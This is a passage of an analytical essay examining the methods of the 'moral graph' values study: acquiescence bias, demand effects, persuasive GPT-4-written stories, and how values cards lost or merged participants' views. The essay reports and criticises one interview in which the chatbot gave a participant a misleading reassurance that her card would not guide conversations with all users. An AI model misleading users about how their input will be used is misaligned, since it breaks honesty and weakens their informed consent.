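Even the weaker effect matters when each edge rests on about 15 votes. If 41% of the public sincerely think a move was wise, a majority of 15 voters would approve it about 25% of the time without yes-saying and 50% of the time with 14.7% yes-sayers. If the public is evenly divided, the same share of yes-sayers raises the chance of a majority from 50% to 72%, while the 4.9% found on Bovitz raises it only to 58%.

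The "not sure" option in the moral graph study may have counteracted yes-saying. Suppose that 14.7% of participants say yes to anything and 20% say "not sure". If an edge needs a yes from more than half of all participants, including those who are unsure, about 54% of the remaining people must sincerely approve, which is a stricter test than an ordinary majority vote. If the researchers excluded the unsure votes before counting, 39% is enough. How they treated these votes therefore matters more here than whether the panel was good or poor.

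Yes-saying affects high agreement rates much less. If 89% of participants say yes and 14.7% would have said yes to anything, sincere support among the others is still about 87%. The difference is small because only about 13% of the yes-sayers would otherwise have said no, which adds roughly 2 percentage points (13% of 14.7%). For an evenly divided public to reach 89% agreement, 78 of every 100 participants would have to say yes to anything, and none of the 53 questions produced a gap anywhere near that size.

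Hill and Roberts correct for yes-saying differently. They take the midpoint between the share who accept the claim and the share who reject its negation. This subtracts half the gap, so 89% would become about 82%. The two methods agree when opinion is evenly divided and differ when it is lopsided. The midpoint is probably too low for a very popular view, because yes-saying can add little to a rate that is already near 100%. Hill and Roberts note that yes-saying distorts estimates of rare beliefs most, and by the same reasoning it should distort estimates of very common ones least. In the worst case, where every yes-sayer privately disagrees, sincere support would be 89 minus 14.7, or about 74%, which is still a large majority.

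So yes-saying of this size can decide close results but can't create near-unanimity by itself. In the moral graph study, it casts less doubt on the finding that 89% of participants thought their card had a fair position than on the individual edges.

### Whether the figures carry over to values

All three averages come from questions about political news, such as whether the Pope endorsed a candidate. These questions have correct answers, even if many participants don't know them. A story about someone who gave up discipline for curiosity has no correct answer to recall, and few participants could have had an opinion about it before reading it.

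This could make yes-saying more common. Hill and Roberts suggest that some people agree by default when a question is new to them or they are uncertain. They found more yes-saying in China than in the United States, perhaps because many of the conspiracy theories concerned American politics. When they asked Chinese participants whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States, results for the two wordings differed by 43 points.

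Hill and Roberts also asked a few questions closer to values. Eighty percent of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not" accept it. That 28-point gap is nearly twice the average on the news questions. On another question, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with the opposite statement.

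Some of this may come from honest answers to statements that aren't exact opposites. Someone who thinks a candidate should concede but has no duty to could agree with both statements about elections. In the other pair, only the original statement includes the word "sometimes". The timing may also have mattered, since the survey took place in December 2020, while Donald Trump was disputing his defeat. In an interview for *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, Hill suspects the effect might have been smaller at a calmer time.

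The most relevant evidence against a large effect comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who compared people with language models in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). They gave 474 people moral dilemmas in logically equivalent versions, so that the same decision sometimes required a yes and sometimes a no. Most of the models leaned towards "no", but the people showed no bias towards either word. A further study with 491 people used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and found the same. Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) that wording influenced people somewhat, but their answers stayed fairly stable.

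These participants came from Prolific, the platform that Klingefjord and colleagues also used, and judged moral questions rather than news, so their answers are a better guide to the moral graph study than the figures from Lucid. However, a dilemma leaves the participant to decide what someone should do, whereas a transition story already explains why the narrator changed. If Prolific participants have little general tendency to say yes, a high yes rate on the stories would have to come from real agreement or from the stories themselves.

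A Swedish experiment also found very little yes-saying. Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, analysed answers from 4,444 members of an online panel. Two of the three groups rated proposals both to enlarge and to shrink the public sector, and both to invest more and to invest less in a multicultural society. In every comparison, fewer than 1% gave the most favourable answer to both opposing proposals.

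That is far below the 22% in the studies that Krosnick and Presser summarise, but Wessman counted only the most favourable of five answers, so the test missed anyone who mildly agreed with both proposals. The same people also saw both versions and could make their answers consistent, whereas Hill and Roberts showed each person only one. The panel members had recruited themselves, so they may have been unusually interested in surveys or politics. The experiment is good evidence that few of these Swedes strongly favoured contradictory proposals on familiar issues, but it can't rule out a bias of 5 or even 10 points.

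Sadurska's *Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?* (2021) reports a similar result for personality questions. In that study, 703 Americans rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 for strong disagreement to +3 for strong agreement. On 15 pairs of opposites, such as "I tell a lot of lies" and "I tell the truth", the average rating was 0.03, almost exactly neutral. Whether "agree" or "disagree" was at the top of the list of answers made hardly any difference. People agreed much more with flattering statements than with unflattering ones, although some may simply have had the flattering traits. A values card describes something admirable almost by definition, so this difference could matter more in the moral graph study than yes-saying does.

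Hill and Roberts also found more yes-saying among very conservative and very liberal participants than among people with weaker views. Suppose that 60% of one party and 40% of the other sincerely think B is wiser than A, and that a fifth of each party say yes to anything. The yes rates are then 68% and 52%, so a study of agreement across the political divide might report that majorities of both parties favour B, even though the parties disagree. The finding about strong ideologues needs some caution because it comes partly from the same Lucid survey that gave misleading results about postgraduates, and people who click carelessly may also place themselves at the ends of a political scale.

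On news headlines, however, yes-saying made the parties look further apart, because participants said yes more readily to claims that suited their own side. Belief in the most widely reported fake stories was 15 points higher among people whose side the story favoured when the question used the original claim, but only about 8 points higher when it used the negation. Whether yes-saying hides or exaggerates a political divide seems to depend on whether people associate the statement with one side. Klingefjord and colleagues designed values cards to avoid ideological slogans, so in their study yes-saying would be more likely to hide a divide.

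No single value of *y* fits all surveys. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (*Political Behavior*, 2026) examines agree/disagree questions that measure dispositions such as populism, racism and sexism. It concludes that the amount of yes-saying varies with the sample and with what researchers measure. Across 160 tests, it also finds that yes-saying can badly distort the relationship between two dispositions, sometimes making a positive relationship appear negative or the reverse.

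The 4.9 and 14.7 points are therefore plausible values to try out on the moral graph study, but they are not estimates of the yes-saying in it. An estimate would require yes rates for the same pair of values in both directions, from the same kind of participants, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't report these.

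## "Did this person become wiser?": what the question suggests

In the moral graph study, GPT-4 wrote every transition story to make the change look like progress, so even participants with no habit of yes-saying had reason to say yes. Klingefjord and colleagues published one story in full, along with the steps that produced it.

### How GPT-4 wrote the discipline-to-curiosity story

The story connects two values cards for the parenting question, in which a 10-year-old won't do his homework. Under "Inspiring Discipline", ChatGPT should attend to role models, examples of discipline, ways to instil it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined actions bring. Under "Igniting Curiosity", it should attend to signs of genuine interest and chances to guide users towards their passions. GPT-4 first picked out values where one could plausibly be a wiser version of another, and also wrote the context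 for the comparison, "When motivation is an issue".

GPT-4 then answered questions in the voice of someone who had already changed. It said that both values were really about achievement and personal growth, and that what had become clearer about the first value was that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. It also explained how items on the discipline card had changed. For example, the sense of achievement could be even more fulfilling when it came from following one's curiosity. The published example has no question about what the person lost by giving up discipline, or about when discipline works better.

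In the resulting eight-sentence story, the narrator used to believe that discipline was "the key to success" and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy raised many questions, which the narrator happily researched for hours with "no need for discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to growth and achievement more enjoyably and sustainably.

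The convert is the only person who describes the change. To say no, a participant has to decide from eight sentences that the narrator has misjudged their own life, and the story gives no evidence for that, such as a friend mentioning that the narrator has stopped doing the laundry.

The question also pairs discipline with exhaustion and curiosity with eyes that "lit up", a detail taken from the curiosity card. People sometimes experience the two values this way, but many others get bored with hobbies or are happiest with a firm routine.

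The story words its claim about discipline more strongly than its claim about curiosity. Few people believe that discipline is *the* key to success, while few would deny that curiosity *can* lead to growth. Someone who thinks discipline matters more in most of life could therefore agree with the narrator on both points. The word "realized" also presupposes that what the narrator came to believe about curiosity is true.

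The context also favours curiosity, which is a natural remedy if the problem is a lack of motivation. If GPT-4 had described the same homework problem as a child avoiding an obligation, discipline would have looked better. The story also differs from the parent's question because it is about an adult who takes up a new interest. The boy is already absorbed in his computer, so he may have plenty of curiosity and still not do his homework.

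Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately made the stories imply a gain, because they wanted participants to judge a specific kind of change and thought this would be difficult without a story to illustrate it. If GPT-4 is good at spotting real improvements, that alone should give its stories a high yes rate. But stories written this way could get a high yes rate even if GPT-4 had chosen badly.

### What participants may have understood by "wiser"

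Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" technically. A person considers value B wiser than value A in some context if, once they learn to choose by B, they no longer need to choose by A in that context. This could be because B clarifies what was important about A, or balances A adequately with other important values. The standard is demanding, since curiosity is wiser than discipline in this sense only if people who have learned to follow their curiosity can do without discipline whenever motivation is an issue.

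In everyday English, "wiser" requires much less. People might call a friend wiser because she learned from a mistake, or because she is calmer than she used to be and has thought about why. Calling someone wiser is also praise, so answering no can feel like criticising the narrator rather than comparing two values.

A teacher might have seen some children flourish once they found a passion and others fail because they had no routine. She would probably say the narrator became wiser, because the narrator now understands something about motivation they had overlooked. If the researchers had asked her whether curious people can do without discipline, she would have said no, but her vote would still count towards an arrow from discipline to curiosity.

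The researchers knew about this gap. They chose "wiser" because they believe it gives most people the right intuitions, and they note that the stories make their intended meaning more likely but don't guarantee it. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls the question a proxy for whether participants find the second value more comprehensive. Neither account reports a check on what participants took "wiser" to mean. It would have helped a lot to also ask whether this person still sometimes needs discipline, because anyone who says yes to both questions isn't using the technical definition.

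Participants refused to rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment, which is some indirect evidence that they did use a narrower meaning of "wiser". In the everyday sense, a person who turns from one to the other might well seem wiser, but the researchers call this a shift in focus, because the person now cares about something different.

### Pleasing the researcher, following the wording and weighing the reasons

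Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all preferred discipline before the survey, and all say yes to the astronomy story. Ana says yes because she suspects the researchers hope to find moral growth, and she wants to help. This is a demand effect, and she would have said no if she had thought they hoped for a no.

Ben hasn't thought about the researchers. The narrator sounds happier than before, and "wiser" seems a fair word for that. If they had asked him whether the old approach, the new one or neither was better, he might have chosen neither.

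Carla had never considered that forcing yourself through a routine can wear you out. She finds the point convincing, and a week later she brings it up in a conversation about her own children.

Only Carla has changed her mind about discipline, though all three count towards the agreement rate. Researchers have studied people like Ana most thoroughly.

### How much the wish to please adds

Orne's anecdote about push-ups illustrates how readily people cooperate with an experimenter, but it doesn't measure how much that cooperation changes an ordinary survey answer. Researchers have since measured this by telling participants outright what they expect.

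*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and others read that they expected less. The effect of this weak cue averaged 0.13 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant in most tasks. In a stronger version, participants read "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less, than normal. The effect then averaged 0.6 standard deviations and exceeded 1 in the most sensitive task.

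These results are useful here because, like an agreement rate, they concern the answers themselves and not just differences between groups. Mummolo and Peterson measured only such differences, but they tried harder to produce a demand effect. In one experiment, participants decided whether the United States should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons. The researchers told some of them that the country was a democracy. Stating the hypothesis made no detectable difference, so the researchers also offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported it. The offer increased the effect of the word "democracy" by 14 percentage points on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but had no detectable effect on a panel from the survey company Qualtrics.

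Many participants may not have been reading closely. Large numbers couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after the researchers had stated it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses a view it attributes to Sood, that inattention explains why Mummolo and Peterson found so little. If so, their result is less reassuring about the moral graph study, whose participants were probably more attentive than people clicking through an ordinary survey, and perhaps keener to be useful. They had just had a long chat that began with an appeal for help and the words "Everyone's input helps!"

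Newer experiments make inattention a less likely explanation. For *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,252 people from Prolific, where Klingefjord and colleagues also found their participants, and checked whether they had taken in the cues. In a game about sharing a dollar, 57% of those who read that the researchers expected greater generosity later said the hypothesis was about giving a large share, compared with 14% of those given no cue. Yet the two groups gave almost the same amount, averaging 35 and 32 cents respectively.

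The second experiment was closer to the question about wisdom because its 752 participants made a yes/no moral judgement. They imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases to help develop medicines, and decided whether to quit. A cue that the researchers expected more people to quit multiplied the odds of that answer by 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.62). On an evenly divided question, this would raise the yes rate from 50% to 53%, but the interval runs from 44% to 62%, so one experiment of this size can't rule out a moderate effect. Combining all three experiments gives a more precise estimate of 0.07 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.17).

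Older studies found somewhat larger effects. Coles and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 results from 52 studies, most of which tested students in person, and found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. The results varied so widely that they would expect a new result to fall anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. A negative result means participants did the opposite of what the researcher expected.

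A simple model turns these figures into yes rates. Suppose participants' approval of a story follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point says yes. If the public is evenly divided, a shift of *d* standard deviations raises the yes rate from 50% to Φ(*d*), where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *d*.

| Evidence | Cue | Average shift | A 50% yes rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
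| Woodley and colleagues, three experiments | "We expect" | 0.07 | 53% |
| de Quidt and colleagues, weak cue | "We expect" | 0.13 | 55% |
| Coles and colleagues | Various explicit cues | 0.21 | 58% |
| de Quidt and colleagues, strong cue | "You will do us a favor" | 0.60 | 73% |

The question about wisdom probably belongs near the top of this table. The researchers asked participants for help, but they didn't say which answer would help. People like Ana might therefore add three to eight percentage points to the share of yes answers on an evenly divided question, and less on one where most people would have said yes anyway.

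Some participants may also answer against what they think the researchers want. Woodley and colleagues describe a study in which regular players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed researchers wanted to link it to the games. In the moral graph study, someone with firm views on abortion who suspected the researchers of trying to soften them might likewise have said no to a story. Demand effects would then make agreement look lower than it is.

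The effects may be larger than the table suggests. According to *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)*, these distortions generally build on subtle cues that researchers don't know about. If that is right, experiments that announce the hypothesis could miss much of the problem. But de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth argue that an explicit statement is likely to tell participants more than the hints in a typical study do. The astronomy story isn't typical, though, because its ending makes the expected answer fairly obvious. In their 2026 review, de Quidt and colleagues conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, but a story with a built-in happy ending may not count as good design.

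### When a changed judgement counts as learning

Klingefjord and colleagues would see convincing Carla as a good outcome. They compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which citizens learn from one another before they vote, and argue that participants who have read the reasoning behind a change can cast a better-informed vote. They also object to averaging the values people hold today, because this would cut off moral learning and select "the fat middle of wisdom". On this view, a rise in agreement after people read a good reason makes the result more informative.

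This reply is strong, because if every changed mind were an artifact, no study could find convergence. The astronomy story also contains a valid point, that forced routines can be tiring while interest can keep someone working for hours. A parent who had thought only of rules and punishments could learn from it.

However, people who deliberate usually hear more than one side and can ask questions. Participants in the moral graph study read an argument for each change but no reply to it. GPT-4 also invented the experience that makes the argument persuasive. When a real person reports that discipline exhausted them and curiosity didn't, listeners learn a little about how motivation works. A made-up story can suggest a possibility, but it provides no evidence of how often it happens. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' chats. That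 would deal with the invented evidence, but participants would still need to hear the other side.

The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a stricter standard in 2023. It hoped that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values for people to check, under three conditions. Moral reasoning must be hard to counterfeit, so that the AI could not write reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. People must be able to check the reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. The 2024 paper omits these conditions.

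GPT-4 probably didn't meet the first one. Its instructions included the question of what had become clearer about the first value, which a good writer can answer whichever value comes first. A story about the opposite move could have a narrator who follows every new interest and ends up with a dozen unfinished projects. A friend persuades the narrator to join an early-morning running group, and the narrator discovers that a routine turns curiosity into achievement. This story sounds about as wise as the astronomy story.

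In the study, GPT-4 wrote stories only for pairs of values that it had first found to be a plausible match. But this safeguard relies on GPT-4's own judgement of which values belong together, so participants need to be able to reject a well-written story when the change in it isn't an improvement.

Klingefjord and colleagues say the stories show that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom. To establish this, they would need to know how often participants approve of false gains. Suppose 80% say yes to a real gain, and 60% say yes to an equally polished story about a change that is not a gain. These participants have some ability to tell the two apart. But if the researchers collected 15 votes on each story and drew an edge whenever a majority said yes, they would draw one for more than 99% of the real gains and about 79% of the false ones.

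No published figure shows how often people approve of false gains, and the researchers call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants. Studies of other model-written text give a rough idea. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary stressing benefits, some included one stressing harms, and others had no summary. Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favorable, and the harm summaries made them 0.27 less favorable. By the same bell-curve calculation, an evenly divided public would end up at about 60% support after reading a benefit summary and 39% after reading a harm summary.

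So AI summaries could move people about equally far in either direction, which the institute's first condition should rule out. The shift was also more than three times the 0.07 that Woodley and colleagues found for announcing a hypothesis. The comparison is approximate because the studies covered different subjects, but it suggests that people like Carla and Ben are a bigger problem for the moral graph than people like Ana.

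The effect on moral judgements could be smaller than the effect on attitudes to health issues. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, and most adults know a good deal about discipline and curiosity from their own lives. The effect could also be larger, because participants in the moral graph study judged the story they had just read, while people in the search experiment gave their views on an issue.

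Xu and colleagues also found that summaries about benefits changed attitudes without clearly changing what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Similarly, a parent might approve of the narrator's change but still enforce homework time as before.

If the story about the unfinished projects and the running group also convinces Carla, she may have learned that people need both values. An arrow from discipline to curiosity would then misrepresent her view, even though she sincerely said yes.

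## From the participant's words to the chatbot's values card

An arrow between two cards can also misrepresent people if either card leaves out part of what a participant said. Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full, so readers can follow one participant's view from the first message to the card.

### How "Do what Jesus would want" became "Religious Adherence"

The participant chose the question from the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. She told the girl to do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She wrote that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder because the baby feels pain and has a soul.

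The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and it asked for a personal story. Instead, she cited the commandment against killing and added that God never exempted babies from it. After that, the chatbot asked about her faith, her past and how she makes decisions, but never returned to the sacredness of life.

She then recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then, she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. The chatbot concluded that she valued "the process of maturation and reflection". That description would fit equally well if someone had lost their faith and become pro-choice, a kind of change she had given no sign of valuing.

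She also said that she had been scared and had not considered the full outcome of her actions, and that she now thinks about how others would feel. When the chatbot asked whether attending to these things helped her find the right path, she said it would if she remembered to look to the Bible, which has guidance for almost any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

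GPT-4 then produced the card "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists four things to attend to: situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The participant had mentioned fear and worry, but not loyalty or blessing.

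She first answered "Yes exactly", on condition that the user is a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, and that ChatGPT would respect each user's own beliefs. When it asked whether she was satisfied with the card, she said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot asked again, but only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

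The chatbot's reassurance was misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to make one model for people of all ideologies and cultures, and the interview's first question was how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. The participant understood this, objected to it, and accepted the card only for a narrower use than the researchers intended. Participants could ask for changes, but the transcript shows no revised card that includes her condition.

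| | Opening message | Card | Final condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT should do | Tell the girl not to have an abortion | Help users adhere to their religious beliefs | The same as the card, but only for Christians |
| Whose beliefs count | What Jesus would want | Whatever the user believes | Whatever a Christian user believes |
| The unborn child | Has a soul and feels pain | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

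Suppose the girl belongs to a church that permits abortion, and she agrees with her church. ChatGPT would tell her not to have an abortion if it followed the opening message, but would help her act on her beliefs if it followed the card. The final condition makes no difference, because the girl is still a Christian. So even if the researchers had recorded the condition, the card would have left out the participant's main point, which was about the life of the child.

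The format of the card doesn't explain this loss. People care about whether an action ends a life for its own sake, so this criterion meets the researchers' definition of a value. GPT-4 could have written a card about protecting the unborn, with items such as the pain the child might feel and the people who could help the girl raise it.

This is one transcript, and probably an unusually hard case, since its opening message scored highest for ideology. It can't show how often cards lost something important. A participant who wants ChatGPT to help a bored child find an interest may get a card that leaves out nothing. A context such as "when the user is a Christian" on the card's edges could also have preserved this participant's condition. But the researchers want the cards to apply in new situations, and their examples of contexts, such as "When advising someone in distress", have nothing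 to do with religion.

### The case for looking beneath slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues consider the interview a success. They call the resulting value "a substantial reduction in ideology" and believe the chat drew out what the participant attends to when she makes choices.

Researchers have good reasons to look beneath slogans. People sometimes repeat a slogan because of peer pressure or because they enjoy sharing a cause, without having thought much about the issue. If researchers recorded slogans as values, a well-funded campaign could change the result. The criteria people use in their own lives should be harder to plant, because people become familiar with them only by living by them.

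A slogan can also leave out a reason that opponents would accept. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of someone who wants ChatGPT to send the girl to her local religious leader. The reason may be that she should have wise people in her life to advise her, which a secular participant could also support. Someone who says "Her body, her choice" may be thinking that people have to live with the decisions they make.

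The institute concedes in a footnote that a rule doesn't always have an underlying value. When it doesn't, the chatbot "tends to find something else" that matters to the participant. That isn't the reason for their position, so agreement about it doesn't show that the original disagreement was superficial. Opponents in the abortion debate who share a love of honest conversation still disagree about abortion for the same reasons as before. Neither published account reports how often this happened, and a card looks the same whether it contains the reason behind a slogan or a substitute.

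The researchers' measure of ideology adds to the problem. They told a language model to treat a response as ideological if it repeats political slogans, passes strong judgement on other people's lives or aims to persuade. An opponent of slavery in 1850 would have met at least the last two criteria. Some people's values are judgements about what nobody should do, and turning such a value into a statement about their own habits makes it less ideological but also less accurate.

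There is some evidence that language models underestimate how much people care about tradition. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. A language model predicted each person's answers to a standard questionnaire about 19 values from their chats. The predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. The interview about abortion shifted in the same direction, from a command that applies to everyone to each user's own beliefs. The study had only 20 participants and used a different chatbot, so it is a reason to check the other cards for the same tendency, but it doesn't show that they have it.

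### How 485 participants ended up with 85 values

Before participants saw a card, software checked whether somebody else had already expressed the same value. It kept a pool of cards, which was empty at the start of the study. After each chat, GPT-4 wrote a new card. The software turned the card's list of things to attend to into an embedding, a string of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and looked for cards in the pool with similar embeddings. A language model then judged whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw that card instead of the new one. Otherwise, the new card joined the pool.

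As written, the criteria for two cards to match are strict. Someone following either card should attend to exactly the same things, and a person whose chat led to one card should feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards should also be about equally detailed, and both people should regard any difference between the cards as an oversight.

Matching reduced the number of values. About 485 participants (97% of 500) got a card, but the graph contains only 85 values. If every card in the pool went into the graph, about 400 participants, or 82% of those with a card, received one that came from someone else's chat. Each value went through matching before anyone could vote on it, because the researchers generated stories and collected votes only for cards in the pool.

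The study had to merge similar cards somehow, because 485 cards make 485 × 484/2 = 117,370 possible pairs to compare, and it had at most 1,500 votes. With 85 cards, there are 3,570 pairs. Many participants surely did hold the same values, but the small number of cards isn't independent evidence that Americans share values, because it also depends on how readily the software classed two cards as the same.

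The "Religious Adherence" card shows what could go wrong. A devout Muslim who wants ChatGPT to help people follow Islam could receive the same card as the Christian participant, since its four items would suit both. The graph would then treat them as sharing one value, even though the Christian participant said that helping the Muslim in this way would violate her faith. Her card may itself have been matched to an existing one, in which case the feelings of loyalty and blessing came from another participant's chat.

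The number of cards also depends on the order in which people take part. Suppose three people hold views at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the software matches views that are no more than 1 apart. If the person in the middle comes first, the other two both match that person's card, so the pool contains one card. If the people at the ends come first, each gets a new card and the person in the middle matches one of them, so the pool contains two. The study used more complex criteria than distance on a line, but early participants still shaped the cards that later ones received.

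According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 95% of participants felt that the matched card represented them well, which leaves about 20 who disagreed if about 400 people had a matched card. This is good evidence that the software rarely made wild mistakes, such as giving a card about discipline to someone who had talked about compassion, but weaker evidence that matching preserved the details. Participants rated the matched card without first seeing the one that GPT-4 had written for them, so they couldn't say which was better and had to notice for themselves what a paraphrase left out.

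The researchers believe they could raise the figure to 99%, for instance by using participants' approval to adjust how the software measures similarity. This adjustment could make the matches more accurate, but it could also favour broad cards, which give people less to object to.

### What changes when a language model rewrites a text

The matching software compared cards that all came from GPT-4. If a model tends to express different views in similar words, the software will find more matches than it would among the participants' own words. Recent research on AI-assisted writing suggests this is a real risk.

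In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use one however they liked. They classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users, who had the model generate a large part of the text. Another language model judged whether each essay took a side. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the group without a model. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 68%.

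The comparison is not fully randomized, because people chose how much to use the model. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral even without it. Heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results as people who wrote alone.

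A second experiment avoids this problem because students and models revised the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to three language models, and used embeddings to compare the models' revisions with the students' own. The students changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models changed it more and mostly towards support for self-driving cars. The models did this even when asked to revise the essay for grammar.

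In one example, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In what should have been a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

The finding about grammar needs qualifying because the expert's feedback also covered the essays' content. When two of the models revised for grammar without the feedback, the meaning shifted only about a third as much on one measure, so most of the shift probably came from the feedback. The researchers also found large shifts from what they call minimal edits, but the models were told to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allows much more than minimal changes.

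A values card departs much further from the original than a grammar edit does, because GPT-4 has to reduce a whole chat to a few short lines in the same format for everyone. The essay experiments don't measure how much the cards distort what participants said, but they make it hard to assume that the distortions are random and cancel out. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review similar findings and suggest that they arise because models learn to predict likely text, which favours common phrasings and viewpoints over rare ones. In one experiment they discuss, Indian participants' essays on topics such as food became more like those of Americans when they wrote with a model's help.

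### A chat can move people without making them more alike

A chat might also change the participants' values. If talking to the same model moved everyone towards the same values, they would sincerely agree afterwards, but the interview would have caused the agreement it was meant to detect.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something close to this with 200 American adults. Each participant read three dilemmas, and for each wrote advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values. The dilemmas set personal interests against social ones, such as a better-paid job in another city against a partner who likes the current city. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants chatted about it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending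 a decision or promoting any value. The remaining participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

After the chat, participants gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as concern for others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the group that only read a text, depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model. The chats took longer than reading, so extra time for thought may explain part of the shift.

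People moved in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that they were converging on the same priorities when they measured how far each person's priorities lay from the group average. Immediately after the chats, priorities had if anything become slightly more varied than in the comparison group. The advice people wrote didn't become more similar either, although it borrowed words and ideas from their own chats. By the third dilemma, people differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but they still favoured different ones.

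This complicates the claim that chats create agreement, because people stay just as far apart when they all shift in the same direction by the same amount. If one person's score for personal focus rises from −1.0 to −0.6 and another's from 0.5 to 0.9, they are still 1.5 points apart. If the interviews in the moral graph study worked the same way, the cards must be similar either because many participants shared values from the start or because GPT-4 and the matching software made different values look the same.

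The same experiment offers a hint that the second explanation is at least partly right. On a scale where identical texts score 1, one model's replies to different people had an average similarity of about 0.89, while the people's own messages averaged only 0.49 to 0.56. Some of this gap probably comes from length, since longer texts about the same dilemma have more in common, and from the fact that every chat began with the same question. Still, anyone who read only the model's side of these chats would have greatly overestimated how alike the participants' thinking was.

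However, a common shift can raise the agreement rate on a yes/no question without bringing people's values closer together, because it moves some people across the threshold from no to yes. If the answer depended entirely on the priority that shifted, a shift of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations would raise the yes rate in an evenly divided public from 50% to between 64% and 69%. Participants in the moral graph study judged the stories in the same session as their chat, when such an effect would be strongest. Rahman and colleagues warn that values recorded right after a chat may partly reflect what the chat brought to mind, and suggest measuring them beforehand or again later.

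Their experiment could also have missed a modest convergence, since changes in how much people differ are harder to detect than changes in an average. Their models only helped people think about a stranger's problem, whereas the chatbot in the moral graph study looked for a personal value that others could relate to and then asked the participant to approve it. That kind of interview might make people converge where a neutral chat did not.

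## Whether approving a paraphrase shows that it is faithful

Participants in the moral graph study could have asked GPT-4 to correct their cards. They know their own values better than anyone else does, so it seems that any card they approved must be accurate. By this argument, nearly all the matched cards were faithful, since 95% of participants felt well represented by theirs.

The argument assumes that people notice when a text misstates their view and say so. Suppose people object to a share *d* of unfaithful cards and never object to a faithful one. If they reject a share *r* of all cards, then a share *r*/*d* of the cards is unfaithful. With 5% rejected, only 5% of the cards are unfaithful if people object to every unfaithful card, but 25% are if they object to one in five. The approval rate therefore means little until we know *d*. Researchers have measured something close to *d* by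 secretly changing people's answers.

### Moral opinions that changed on the page

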